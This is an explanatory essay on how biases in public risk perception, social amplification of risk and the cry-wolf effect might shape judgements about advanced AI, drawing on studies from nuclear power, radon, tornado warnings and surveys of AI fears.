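# How biases in public risk perception could distort judgement about advanced AI

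## What makes a danger feel large or small?

Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for people's judgements of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Research on it grew in the 1970s, when engineers and officials wanted to know why the public accepted cars and cigarettes but resisted nuclear power. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same kind of question, which is harder to answer because specialists disagree widely about how large the danger is. The older research dealt mostly with hazards that have a known death toll, which makes it easier to see where fear is out of proportion to harm.

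How much people fear a danger can be a very poor guide to how many people it kills. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 35.2% of Americans said they were afraid or very afraid of sharks, and 19.3% said the same of catching seasonal flu. Unprovoked shark attacks killed nine people worldwide in 2025, against a ten-year average of six, according to Florida Museum's *Global shark bites return to average in 2025* (2026). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that flu kills thousands of Americans in a mild season and tens of thousands in a severe one. The comparison is a little unfair, since most people who catch flu recover, and people can fear sharks while knowing they will never meet one.

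### Warnings, outcomes and reactions

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a virus, a reactor or a computer program. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe people think a hazard's harm is, whatever its measured risk. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes early models that combined severity with probability, and other research that equated risk judgements with probability alone. The difference matters when reading surveys, because someone who calls a hazard "high risk" may mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe.

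A warning sign, such as tremors under a volcano, is an event or finding that is evidence of a larger danger to come. When somebody issues a warning based on such signs, the harm may or may not follow.

| | The harm comes | The harm does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Correct warning, but a miss if people ignored it | False alarm |
| **Nobody warned** | Miss | Uneventful quiet |

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur, and a miss is a harm that occurs without a warning or after people ignored one. False alarms include warnings that were mistaken from the start, warnings of a real danger that by chance did no harm, and warnings that led people to prevent the harm.

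Over-reacting or under-reacting to a danger means responding more or less strongly than the evidence available at the time justified, regardless of what happens afterwards. Suppose geologists tell a mayor that a volcano has a one in five chance of erupting this month. Evacuating the town would cost $20 million and would prevent all the harm from an eruption, which the mayor values at $500 million if everyone is at home. The expected loss from staying is 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million, which is five times the cost of evacuating, so the mayor should evacuate. If the volcano then stays quiet, as it will four times in five, the town will have had a false alarm, but the mayor will not have over-reacted. Keeping everyone at home would have been an under-reaction even then.

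People find this hard to keep in mind. In a 1988 study of outcome bias, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students and varied only how the patient fared. The students judged the same decision, made on the same odds, to be worse when the patient died. People can make the reverse mistake when a feared harm never happens, and dismiss reasonable precautions as an over-reaction. The definition also leaves room for disagreement, because two careful people can read the same evidence and differ over the probability of harm or the value of what is at stake. With AI both are in dispute, so anyone who alleges over-reaction or under-reaction needs to state the estimates they are using.

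### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a given benefit. Starr concluded that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues preferred to ask people directly. Their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* founded the psychometric paradigm, which measures attitudes to hazards by questionnaire.

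Participants rate a list of hazards (thirty in the original study, from vaccinations to handguns) on a set of scales. They rate whether exposure is voluntary, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed and scientists understand the risk, and whether the people exposed can control it. They also rate whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely death is if things go wrong. The researchers average the ratings for each hazard on each scale, then look at which scales rise and fall together. Hazards that people call uncontrollable, for instance, tend also to be ones they call catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, reduces the scales to two main dimensions.

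Researchers map hazards on two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. *Perception of Risk*, Slovic's 1987 summary of a decade of this work in *Science*, mapped 81 hazards. Bicycles were low on both dimensions, microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and nuclear reactor accidents were high on both. Dread mattered most, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

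The same article reported how four groups ranked the thirty hazards from most to least risky. Three were lay groups from Eugene, Oregon: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of a business and professional club. The fourth was made up of professional risk assessors.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
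| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings followed annual deaths closely, but the lay rankings followed them only loosely. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, even though they estimated that it would kill fewer Americans in an average year than any other hazard on the list. Mistaken beliefs about the death toll therefore don't explain its high ranking. They seem to have been thinking of a possible disaster. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, they multiplied their estimate for nuclear power about a hundredfold, far more than for other hazards. The same people had little concern about X-rays, which also involve radiation, but which they saw as voluntary and familiar.

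These samples were small and local, with only fifteen experts, but later researchers have tested the two-dimensional map on much larger ones. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on nine of the classic scales. The scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in the hazards' average risk ratings, but most of the explanatory power came from a single dimension close to dread. The next dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and lack of knowledge were tied to dread at least as strongly as to any separate factor. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the split into two dimensions "may oversimplify" risk perception. *Public health crisis as a stress test* similarly found that, in American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, control and voluntariness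 formed a third factor in half the cases. Dread remains a good predictor of how risky people will think a hazard is. Unfamiliarity is a weaker one, though it usefully describes some hazards.

### Shortcuts in judging likelihood and scale

The psychometric studies describe which hazards worry people. Other experiments examine how people reach their judgements, and several show people making mistakes by their own standards.

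Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, participants listened to a list of names and then judged whether it had more men or more women. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of the 99 participants, 80 chose the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. The shortcut works reasonably well when the examples people remember are a fair sample of the world. Memory is a skewed sample of causes of death, because a shark attack makes the news and a death from flu usually does not. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain how minor risks come to arouse strong public concern, a wider process that includes news coverage.

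When people have a vivid outcome in mind, they can overlook how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated it in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a loss. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. A 99-fold increase in the chance of a shock raised the price by less than half. If people respond to public risks in the same way, a frightening danger would cause much the same alarm whether its odds were one in a hundred or one in a million. Reassurance about the odds would then do little good, and evidence that the odds were worsening may do little to raise concern.

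People can also be insensitive to the number of lives at stake. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants to judge programmes that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugee camps and save 4,500 lives. Participants thought the programme more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000, where the same number of lives was a smaller share of the total. This insensitivity tends to make people under-react to the largest disasters, which do not feel as much larger as they are. Probability neglect can cause over-reaction or under-reaction, depending on whether the outcome is vivid. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out for any particular hazard.

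### The dispute over the word "bias"

Slovic and Sunstein have long disagreed about whether all this amounts to bias. Slovic wrote in 1987 that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions." In his view, lay people sometimes lack facts, but their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes things that a count of deaths leaves out: whether those exposed chose the danger, whether they can control it, whether they also gain from it, and whether it threatens future generations. Slovic adds that the count itself involves a choice of values. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal but more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner, and neither measure is the objective one. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, similarly calls it "not entirely accurate" to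 treat lay judgements as irrational.

Sunstein replied in *The Laws of Fear*, a 2002 review of Slovic's collected papers. He grants that people may reasonably care about fairness, or about especially painful deaths. But he thinks much of the disagreement between lay people and experts about risk comes from factual mistakes, and that some of the supposed values rest on doubtful distinctions. For example, people describe the risk of flying as involuntary and that of driving as voluntary, though passengers choose to board planes and many commuters have no real alternative to the car. If officials defer to such judgements, they spend money on small dangers when it could have saved more lives elsewhere.

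The nuclear power figures show why the argument is so hard to settle. League members ranked the hazard first even though they knew that few people died in an ordinary year, which supports Slovic's view that they were weighing catastrophe. Yet their ranking also depended on how bad they believed a disastrous year would be and how probable they thought one was, and those beliefs may be false. One would have to correct them and see whether the ranking changed. If it did, "bias" or simply "error" would be a fair description. If people kept their ranking, the disagreement would be about values, on which experts have no special authority. The experiments with names and electric shocks are better evidence for Sunstein, since misremembering a list serves no obvious value.

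### Where AI falls on the map

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychometric method to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated it and six other digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI scored highest for unfamiliarity, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media, at 3.56. Its dread score of 4.39 was above the middle of the scale but typical of the seven hazards, and lower than the scores for malware and identity theft. Participants rated it one of the least risky hazards, at 3.94, compared with 6.34 for the theft of login details. Participants who dreaded generative AI more also rated it riskier, but how unfamiliar they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they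 thought it was.

Usefulness may explain part of that low rating. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safer, a pattern seen from gene technology to nuclear energy. The wording of the survey probably matters more. Carbone and colleagues asked office workers about a tool for making text and pictures, in a questionnaire about cybersecurity. A question about AI systems that escape human control might well have drawn far more dread. AI has also changed a great deal since April 2025, and by October 2026 it ranked high among American fears in a newer Chapman survey, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

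American voters rate AI dangers on the scale of whole societies as more likely than AI experts do, according to *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). This gap resembles the one over nuclear power, except that the risk assessors of the 1970s could rank motor vehicles or smoking by annual deaths. AI experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe have no such data, and they too are judging something new whose worst effects, if they come, lie in the future. The gap alone therefore cannot show which group is closer to the truth.

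## How does a society amplify one danger and ignore another?

The surveys of dread and unfamiliarity questioned people individually, but few of those people had ever measured radiation or seen the inside of a reactor. They knew about such dangers from journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, all of whom choose what to pass on and how to put it. In their 1988 paper, Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for tracing how news of a danger travels through these sources. They wanted to know why an event that experts judge minor can upset a whole country while its people live calmly with something much deadlier.

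### From an event to its ripples

In communications theory, "amplification" means any increase or decrease in a signal's strength between sender and receiver. The framework keeps this analogy but usually uses a separate term for each direction. In social amplification, media, institutions and conversation make a risk seem larger and have wider effects. In social attenuation, they make a risk draw less concern than its harm would suggest.

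The sequence starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of a polluted well. People draw signals from it about the hazard and whoever is in charge of it. The signals travel through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, news media, activist groups, and networks of friends and colleagues. At every station people ignore most of what reaches them, interpret the rest, judge what it means for things they value, and send on a new message.

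This filtering can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those two routes, although its staff knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

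Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that may strengthen concern: volume, open dispute among experts, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. Volume may matter even when coverage is balanced, because reassuring statements do not reliably cancel frightening ones. How people respond then depends on their mental shortcuts and values, the groups they belong to, what the event seems to signal about the future, and whether a place or product becomes stigmatized.

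People's responses to a risk have further consequences, which the paper compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples reach the victims, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry, and sometimes quite different technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. People also notice and react to such losses, which can start another round of amplification.

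### Three Mile Island, step by step

The paper's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held, and nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside.

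The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the edge of the site throughout would have received less than 100 millirem. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny projected less than one extra cancer death among those two million people, some 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The commission concluded that the main health effect was mental distress. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh later followed more than 32,000 people who had lived within five miles, and found no consistent rise in cancer deaths up to 1998. In 1997, the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and argued that lung cancer and leukaemia had increased downwind, which would require much higher doses than the official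 estimates. Most radiation scientists accept the official estimates.

The signals people received in the first days were far more alarming than these figures. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, announced that everything was under control. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor repeated this at a press conference and had to correct it the same day, so the public quickly learned that the company's word was unreliable. On the third day a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent. Officials at the regulator's headquarters misunderstood where the reading came from and recommended an evacuation. The governor, Dick Thornburgh, then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

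That weekend, reporters relayed officials' warning that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Kasperson and colleagues cite this report as a clear case of dramatisation. Engineers soon worked out that the bubble could not explode, because the reactor held too little free oxygen. Many Americans could also already picture the worst case, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

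The governor's advice applied to a few thousand people. About 144,000 left.

The effects of the Three Mile Island accident lasted for decades. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. The regulator rewrote its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspectorate. Tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in Washington. Between 1980 and 1984 American utilities cancelled 51 planned reactors, and the regulator did not approve construction of another until 2012. According to Kasperson and colleagues, some of the response may have added to the danger. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although starting and stopping are the riskiest stages of running one. They suggest that the accident may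 also have made people warier of chemical plants and genetic engineering, but they offer no measurements to show this.

Some of what followed the accident had other causes. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, building costs and interest rates were climbing, and utilities had begun cancelling reactors years earlier. The framework is useful for listing consequences of this kind, but it provides no method for working out how many would have happened anyway.

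### Why a small accident can matter more than a large one

A train crash that kills dozens of people usually has little effect beyond the families involved, because people know that trains sometimes crash. An accident that kills nobody can have much larger consequences if people take it to mean that a technology is poorly understood or badly run. The difference lies in the event's signal value, which is how strongly it suggests that worse may follow, apart from the harm it did. Paul Slovic linked signal value to the map of dread and unfamiliarity, with accidents involving dreaded and unfamiliar hazards having the highest signal value.

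Signal value can help us judge whether the reaction to Three Mile Island was reasonable. A 1975 government study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By March 1979, American commercial reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so. At the official rate, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was about 2.5%, but at a rate of one in 1,000 it was about 39%. The accident was therefore about sixteen times as likely at the higher rate, which gave an observer who had trusted the official estimate good reason to trust it less. Judging the accident only by its radiation dose of 1 millirem would miss this evidence. People who became more worried about nuclear power in April 1979 were not necessarily making a mistake, although this does not justify every later decision, or any fear of the hydrogen bubble once engineers had ruled out an explosion.

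Announcements, like accidents, can have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are hiding something. When scientists argue over a health study, people may infer that nobody understands the hazard. Regulators who correctly say that a pollutant in the water supply is a very small risk compared with others may seem not to care about the people who drink it. Kasperson and colleagues offer these as likely interpretations but did not test them.

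### Radon and other hidden hazards

*The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) singles out low-level radiation as a subject on which minor events cause strong public concern. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and collects in houses, is an exception. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among smokers. The average American receives around 200 millirem from radon every year, about 200 times the average dose from the accident at Three Mile Island.

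Pennsylvania has some of the highest radon levels in the country. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the new Limerick nuclear plant there, set off the radiation alarms on his way into work. The source turned out to be his own house, where the radon concentration was several hundred times the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency now advises owners to act. The case made national news, and federal officials then urged people to test their homes. People did not flee the suburbs, and many owners have never tested their homes.

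Radon is easy to ignore because it is natural and has no smell, and no company put it there. It kills people one at a time, decades after exposure, through lung cancer, which most people associate with cigarettes. No single death can be traced to radon with certainty, so reporters have no specific event to cover. Homeowners also have a financial reason not to test, since a high reading may make a house harder to sell.

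Roger and Jeanne Kasperson argued in their 1991 essay *Hidden Hazards* that societies overlook hazards partly on purpose and partly by accident. They described five kinds of overlooked hazard.

| Kind of hazard | Why it draws little concern |
|---|---|
| Global and elusive | Effects build up slowly, after long delays, and spread across many countries |
| Ideological | Concern would conflict with widely held values, so people play down the harm or stress the benefits |
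| Marginal | The victims are poor or remote, and have little influence |
| Amplification-driven | Most of the damage is in the ripples, which standard risk assessments leave out |
| Value-threatening | Technology alters institutions and ways of life faster than people can agree on a response |

Radon's effects are slow and diffuse, like those of the first kind, though it is not a global problem in the same sense. The list leaves out money, which seems a serious omission. Cantor and colleagues later studied the American opioid epidemic and found that the framework helped to describe the muted public response as the danger grew before 2011, but did not account enough for economic incentives. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) report that finding in *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of research on their own idea. They acknowledge that most of this research concerns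 amplification, even though attenuation is just as common.

Conversation can also keep a hazard hidden. In *Making sense of risk together*, Perlstein (2026) surveyed Dutch adults and found that they were less inclined to talk about a risk that society treats as normal. Her review of earlier studies suggests that talking tends to strengthen the attitudes people already hold, so it can make worried people more worried while leaving relaxed people unconcerned. Her surveys measured willingness to talk, not actual conversations.

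Hazards also compete for news coverage. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 articles about risk that 17 American news outlets published between 2000 and July 2021. Earlier researchers had usually searched for coverage of one hazard at a time, but Bryce and colleagues searched for general words such as "risk", "threat" and "safety". They then used software to sort the articles by subject and looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. They counted a story as a signal event if it had at least two such days within a month, each with at least 15 articles.

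Only 14 events qualified in more than two decades, among them the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Five of the 14 concerned COVID-19, its effects or the vaccines against it. As the pandemic dominated the news, coverage of women's health and the opioid crisis shrank, although American deaths from opioid overdoses rose sharply in 2020. Some of that shift was surely sensible given the threat from the virus, but it shows that a danger can lose attention for reasons unrelated to any change in the danger itself.

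### Putting the framework to the test

Ortwin Renn and colleagues (1992), including several of the people who first proposed the framework, made the first large attempt to test it. They selected 128 hazard events in the United States, including natural disasters, industrial accidents, common causes of death and slow-acting pollutants, and counted the news stories about each in a press database. Panels of experts and students then judged each event's physical harm, how risky it would seem, how strongly the public would respond and how it would affect wider society.

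The results made the public look fairly sensible. The volume of news coverage was roughly proportional to the physical damage. Perceived risk and groups' readiness to mobilise depended more on how many people an event exposed than on how many it killed or injured. Signs of incompetent management and the chance to blame a company or agency also seemed to matter a great deal. But the study measured only news coverage directly. Panels estimated the public response and the social consequences, so the correlations may partly reflect the panellists' own theories of how the public behaves.

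In their 2003 review of fifteen years of work, the Kaspersons, Nick Pidgeon and Slovic wrote that heavy and prolonged media coverage had not been enough to produce amplification in six case studies from the same research programme, and that some of the ripple effects the researchers expected did not occur. Amplification seemed to require several factors together, including distrust of those in charge.

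Laboratory experiments allow more control but are less realistic. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier studied how information about a risk changes as it passes from person to person. They used triclosan, an antibacterial agent then common in soap and toothpaste, whose safety was in dispute. They set up 15 chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read a set of articles giving different views of triclosan and told a second person about it, who told a third, and so on.

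The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and different chains' versions grew less alike. Impressions of triclosan's danger survived better than the facts, because people reshaped the message to fit what they already thought and so influenced the next listener. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings became extreme, even when the original message contradicted them. The process can therefore produce complacency as well as alarm, depending on a group's initial leaning.

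Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread makes the distortion worse. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains of written messages. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy and half with food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words of articles balanced between good and bad points, then wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person read only the previous message in one branch, but also read the original articles in the other.

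Messages became more negative as they passed from person to person. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Rereading the balanced articles reduced the sixth person's rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but had no clear effect on how negative their message was.

The evidence on dread is weaker than the paper's conclusions imply. Jagiello and Hills write that negativity increased faster for the dreaded topic, and it did rise significantly in the nuclear chains and not in the others. But they found no significant difference when they compared the two rates of increase directly. Participants' ratings of the danger rose by about 13 points out of 100 for both topics. Because the study used only one topic of each kind, it also can't separate the effect of dread from that of other differences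 between a reactor and a food colouring. The finding that the correction failed is based on only seven nuclear chains, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Another experiment with triclosan, reported in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that stress can reduce amplification. Participants read six articles and had 17 minutes to write a message to someone else. Those the researchers had put under stress reported less concern and passed on less alarming messages. If this holds outside the laboratory, a frightened population will not necessarily spread fear faster than a calm one.

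### Generative AI in the Korean press

Researchers have begun applying the framework to AI. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 56,468 Korean articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 news outlets on the portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten of the best-liked comments under each article, for a total of 68,393. They treated the press and the commenters as two stations and asked whether concern passed from one to the other.

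Software grouped the texts by topic. The largest topics in the articles were business uses of AI, robots, computer chips and the stock market. The largest in the comments were short selling (betting that a share price will fall), smartphones and Korean internet companies, followed by the regulation of games and losses on cryptocurrency. Many people commenting on AI news were evidently thinking about their investments.

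Kim and Jung then compared both sets of topics with 22 risks of generative AI taken from earlier research. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they used cosine similarity to measure how alike the lists were. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
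| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage (0.482) |

"Hallucination" here means false or nonsensical output, and "leakage" means the escape of confidential information. The two lists share three of their five risks, but only the commenters' list includes jobs, and only the journalists' list includes cybersecurity. Kim and Jung conclude that the press amplified some risks but had limited influence on the public.

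That is a fair warning against assuming that readers worry about whatever newspapers print, but it is a weak measurement of amplification. A similarity score shows what people were writing about, so someone who mentions misuse to dismiss it may score as high as someone who is terrified of it. The scores differ little, and Kim and Jung treat anything under 0.5 as not meaningful, which rules out most of the commenters' list. They also did not examine whether comments changed after bursts of coverage. People who comment on business news are an unusual sample of the public, and the list of 22 risks came largely from government guidelines on using AI at work, so it barely covers catastrophe. The data end more than two years before the alarm of September 2026.

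Two other studies suggest that alarming material about AI attracts an audience, at least online. Schwarz, cited by Kim and Jung, analysed 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI and found that those emphasising a threat to society attracted more views and comments. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations. People who noticed more hallucinations also tended to perceive more media hype, see AI as riskier and be more willing to share information about it, but they were no more likely to check whether that information was true. The survey cannot show which of these attitudes came first.

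### Does the framework explain anything?

The oldest objection to the framework is that a signal can only be amplified if it had some correct strength to begin with. Steve Rayner argued in 1988 that the framework treats the experts' estimate as the real risk and everything after it as distortion. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to answer this in advance in the original paper, writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. They even said amplification could be a corrective, by which society accounts for harms that technical assessments leave out. Yet the same paper opens with the puzzle of why the public reacts so strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which is only a puzzle if the experts' estimate is the standard. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises a related doubt about whether the coverage or the risk itself is amplified.

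Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett have proposed that researchers stop measuring public reactions against expert estimates of risk and instead study how groups come to see each other's reactions as excessive or complacent. This avoids taking sides, but governments still have to decide which reactions are excessive or complacent. A less drastic solution is to use "amplification" only for the growth of concern and its effects, and to judge separately whether the response was too large for the evidence available. Three Mile Island was plainly a case of amplification, but how much of the response was over-reaction depends on how much the accident revealed about other reactors. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far apart, so they provide no agreed standard for judging the public's reaction.

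Other critics question whether the media generally exaggerate risk. In 1996, William Freudenburg and colleagues re-examined the 128 hazard events and found that only measures of an event's seriousness significantly predicted how much coverage it received. They found no general tendency to exaggerate risks or to favour stories hostile to technology. Earlier work by Barbara Combs and Slovic had found that newspapers gave far more space to violent and dramatic deaths than to deaths from disease. These findings can both be true, since reporters may cover accidents roughly in line with their severity and still neglect hazards like radon, which kill without producing an event. The volume of coverage is also a crude measure, because two articles of the same length can leave very different impressions. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts that the perceived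 risk of genetically modified food rose and fell with British coverage, while people's view of its benefits stayed low for at least a year after the first reports.

The most damaging criticism of the framework is that it can accommodate any outcome, since panic counts as amplification and indifference as attenuation. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues state that it "is a conceptual framework and not a theory" and agree that it does not predict social outcomes. They defend it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses to test. That defence is reasonable, and the message chains show that parts of the framework can produce falsifiable predictions. But nobody can use it to predict from the details of a new hazard whether the public will be alarmed. Cantor and colleagues found another limit when they applied it to opioids. It helped them arrange the history of the response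 but not judge whether that response had been appropriate.

The framework also predates social media, where ordinary users can reach as many people as a newspaper and software decides much of what they see. The 2022 review asks whether amplification by a platform's ranking system is still "social" in the original sense. It notes that stories arousing fear, disgust or surprise spread more readily online, and that platforms profit from the attention. It recommends that researchers spend less effort counting which messages spread and more studying why they spread and how they affect people's decisions.

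## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

People also judge a warning by how earlier ones turned out. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" for fun so often that the villagers ignore him when a real wolf comes. Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people less likely to believe or respond to later warnings. The fable is an imperfect model because the boy was lying, while most forecasters are honestly trying to interpret uncertain evidence.

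The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea in the laboratory. He told volunteers that they would soon receive a painful electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again, recording their physical reactions. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible. The experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984) also varied the timing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the volunteers' chances to protect themselves. In some experiments, he tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false.

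These volunteers could not consult neighbours or watch the news, as people facing a real hazard usually can. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, notes this as a limit of the research.

### Learning from alarms that come to nothing

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds or by experiencing the outcomes, and the two can lead to opposite mistakes. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 units. Of the students who read these odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to discover the odds by drawing sample outcomes on a computer.

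People who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events, partly because they see too few of them. Someone who tries a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss seven times has a 48% chance of never meeting that loss (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Sheltering from a tornado is a similar choice, because it is always a small inconvenience and most households never experience the disaster it protects against. After a dozen warnings and no tornado, sheltering can seem pointless to a family judging by its own experience, even if the advice was sound every time.

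James Bliss and colleagues tested how people respond to machine alarms they have learned are unreliable. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most participants roughly matched their response rate to these figures. This is a poor strategy when missing an emergency could do serious harm, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies.

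*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews earlier work and reports four new experiments with 256 people. Participants used an alarm in a simulated quality-control job while also doing other tasks. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, most ignored a significant number. When they could check an alarm against other data, this cry-wolf effect was much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but adding another task did affect the result.

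Missed events can also make people distrust forecasts. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023), described in Nautilus, participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, regardless of the forecast, because they had stopped trusting reassuring forecasts. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect their credibility may therefore lose it by missing real events.

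### Tornado warnings in the United States

Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records how they turn out. About 75% are false alarms, a share known as the false alarm ratio. A warning counts as false if no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one struck nearby.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck areas with different false alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. They adjusted for other influences, including the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places) in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on how they defined the local ratio.

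These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter had no record of who took shelter. They inferred from the additional deaths that people had ignored warnings. Areas with high false alarm ratios may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

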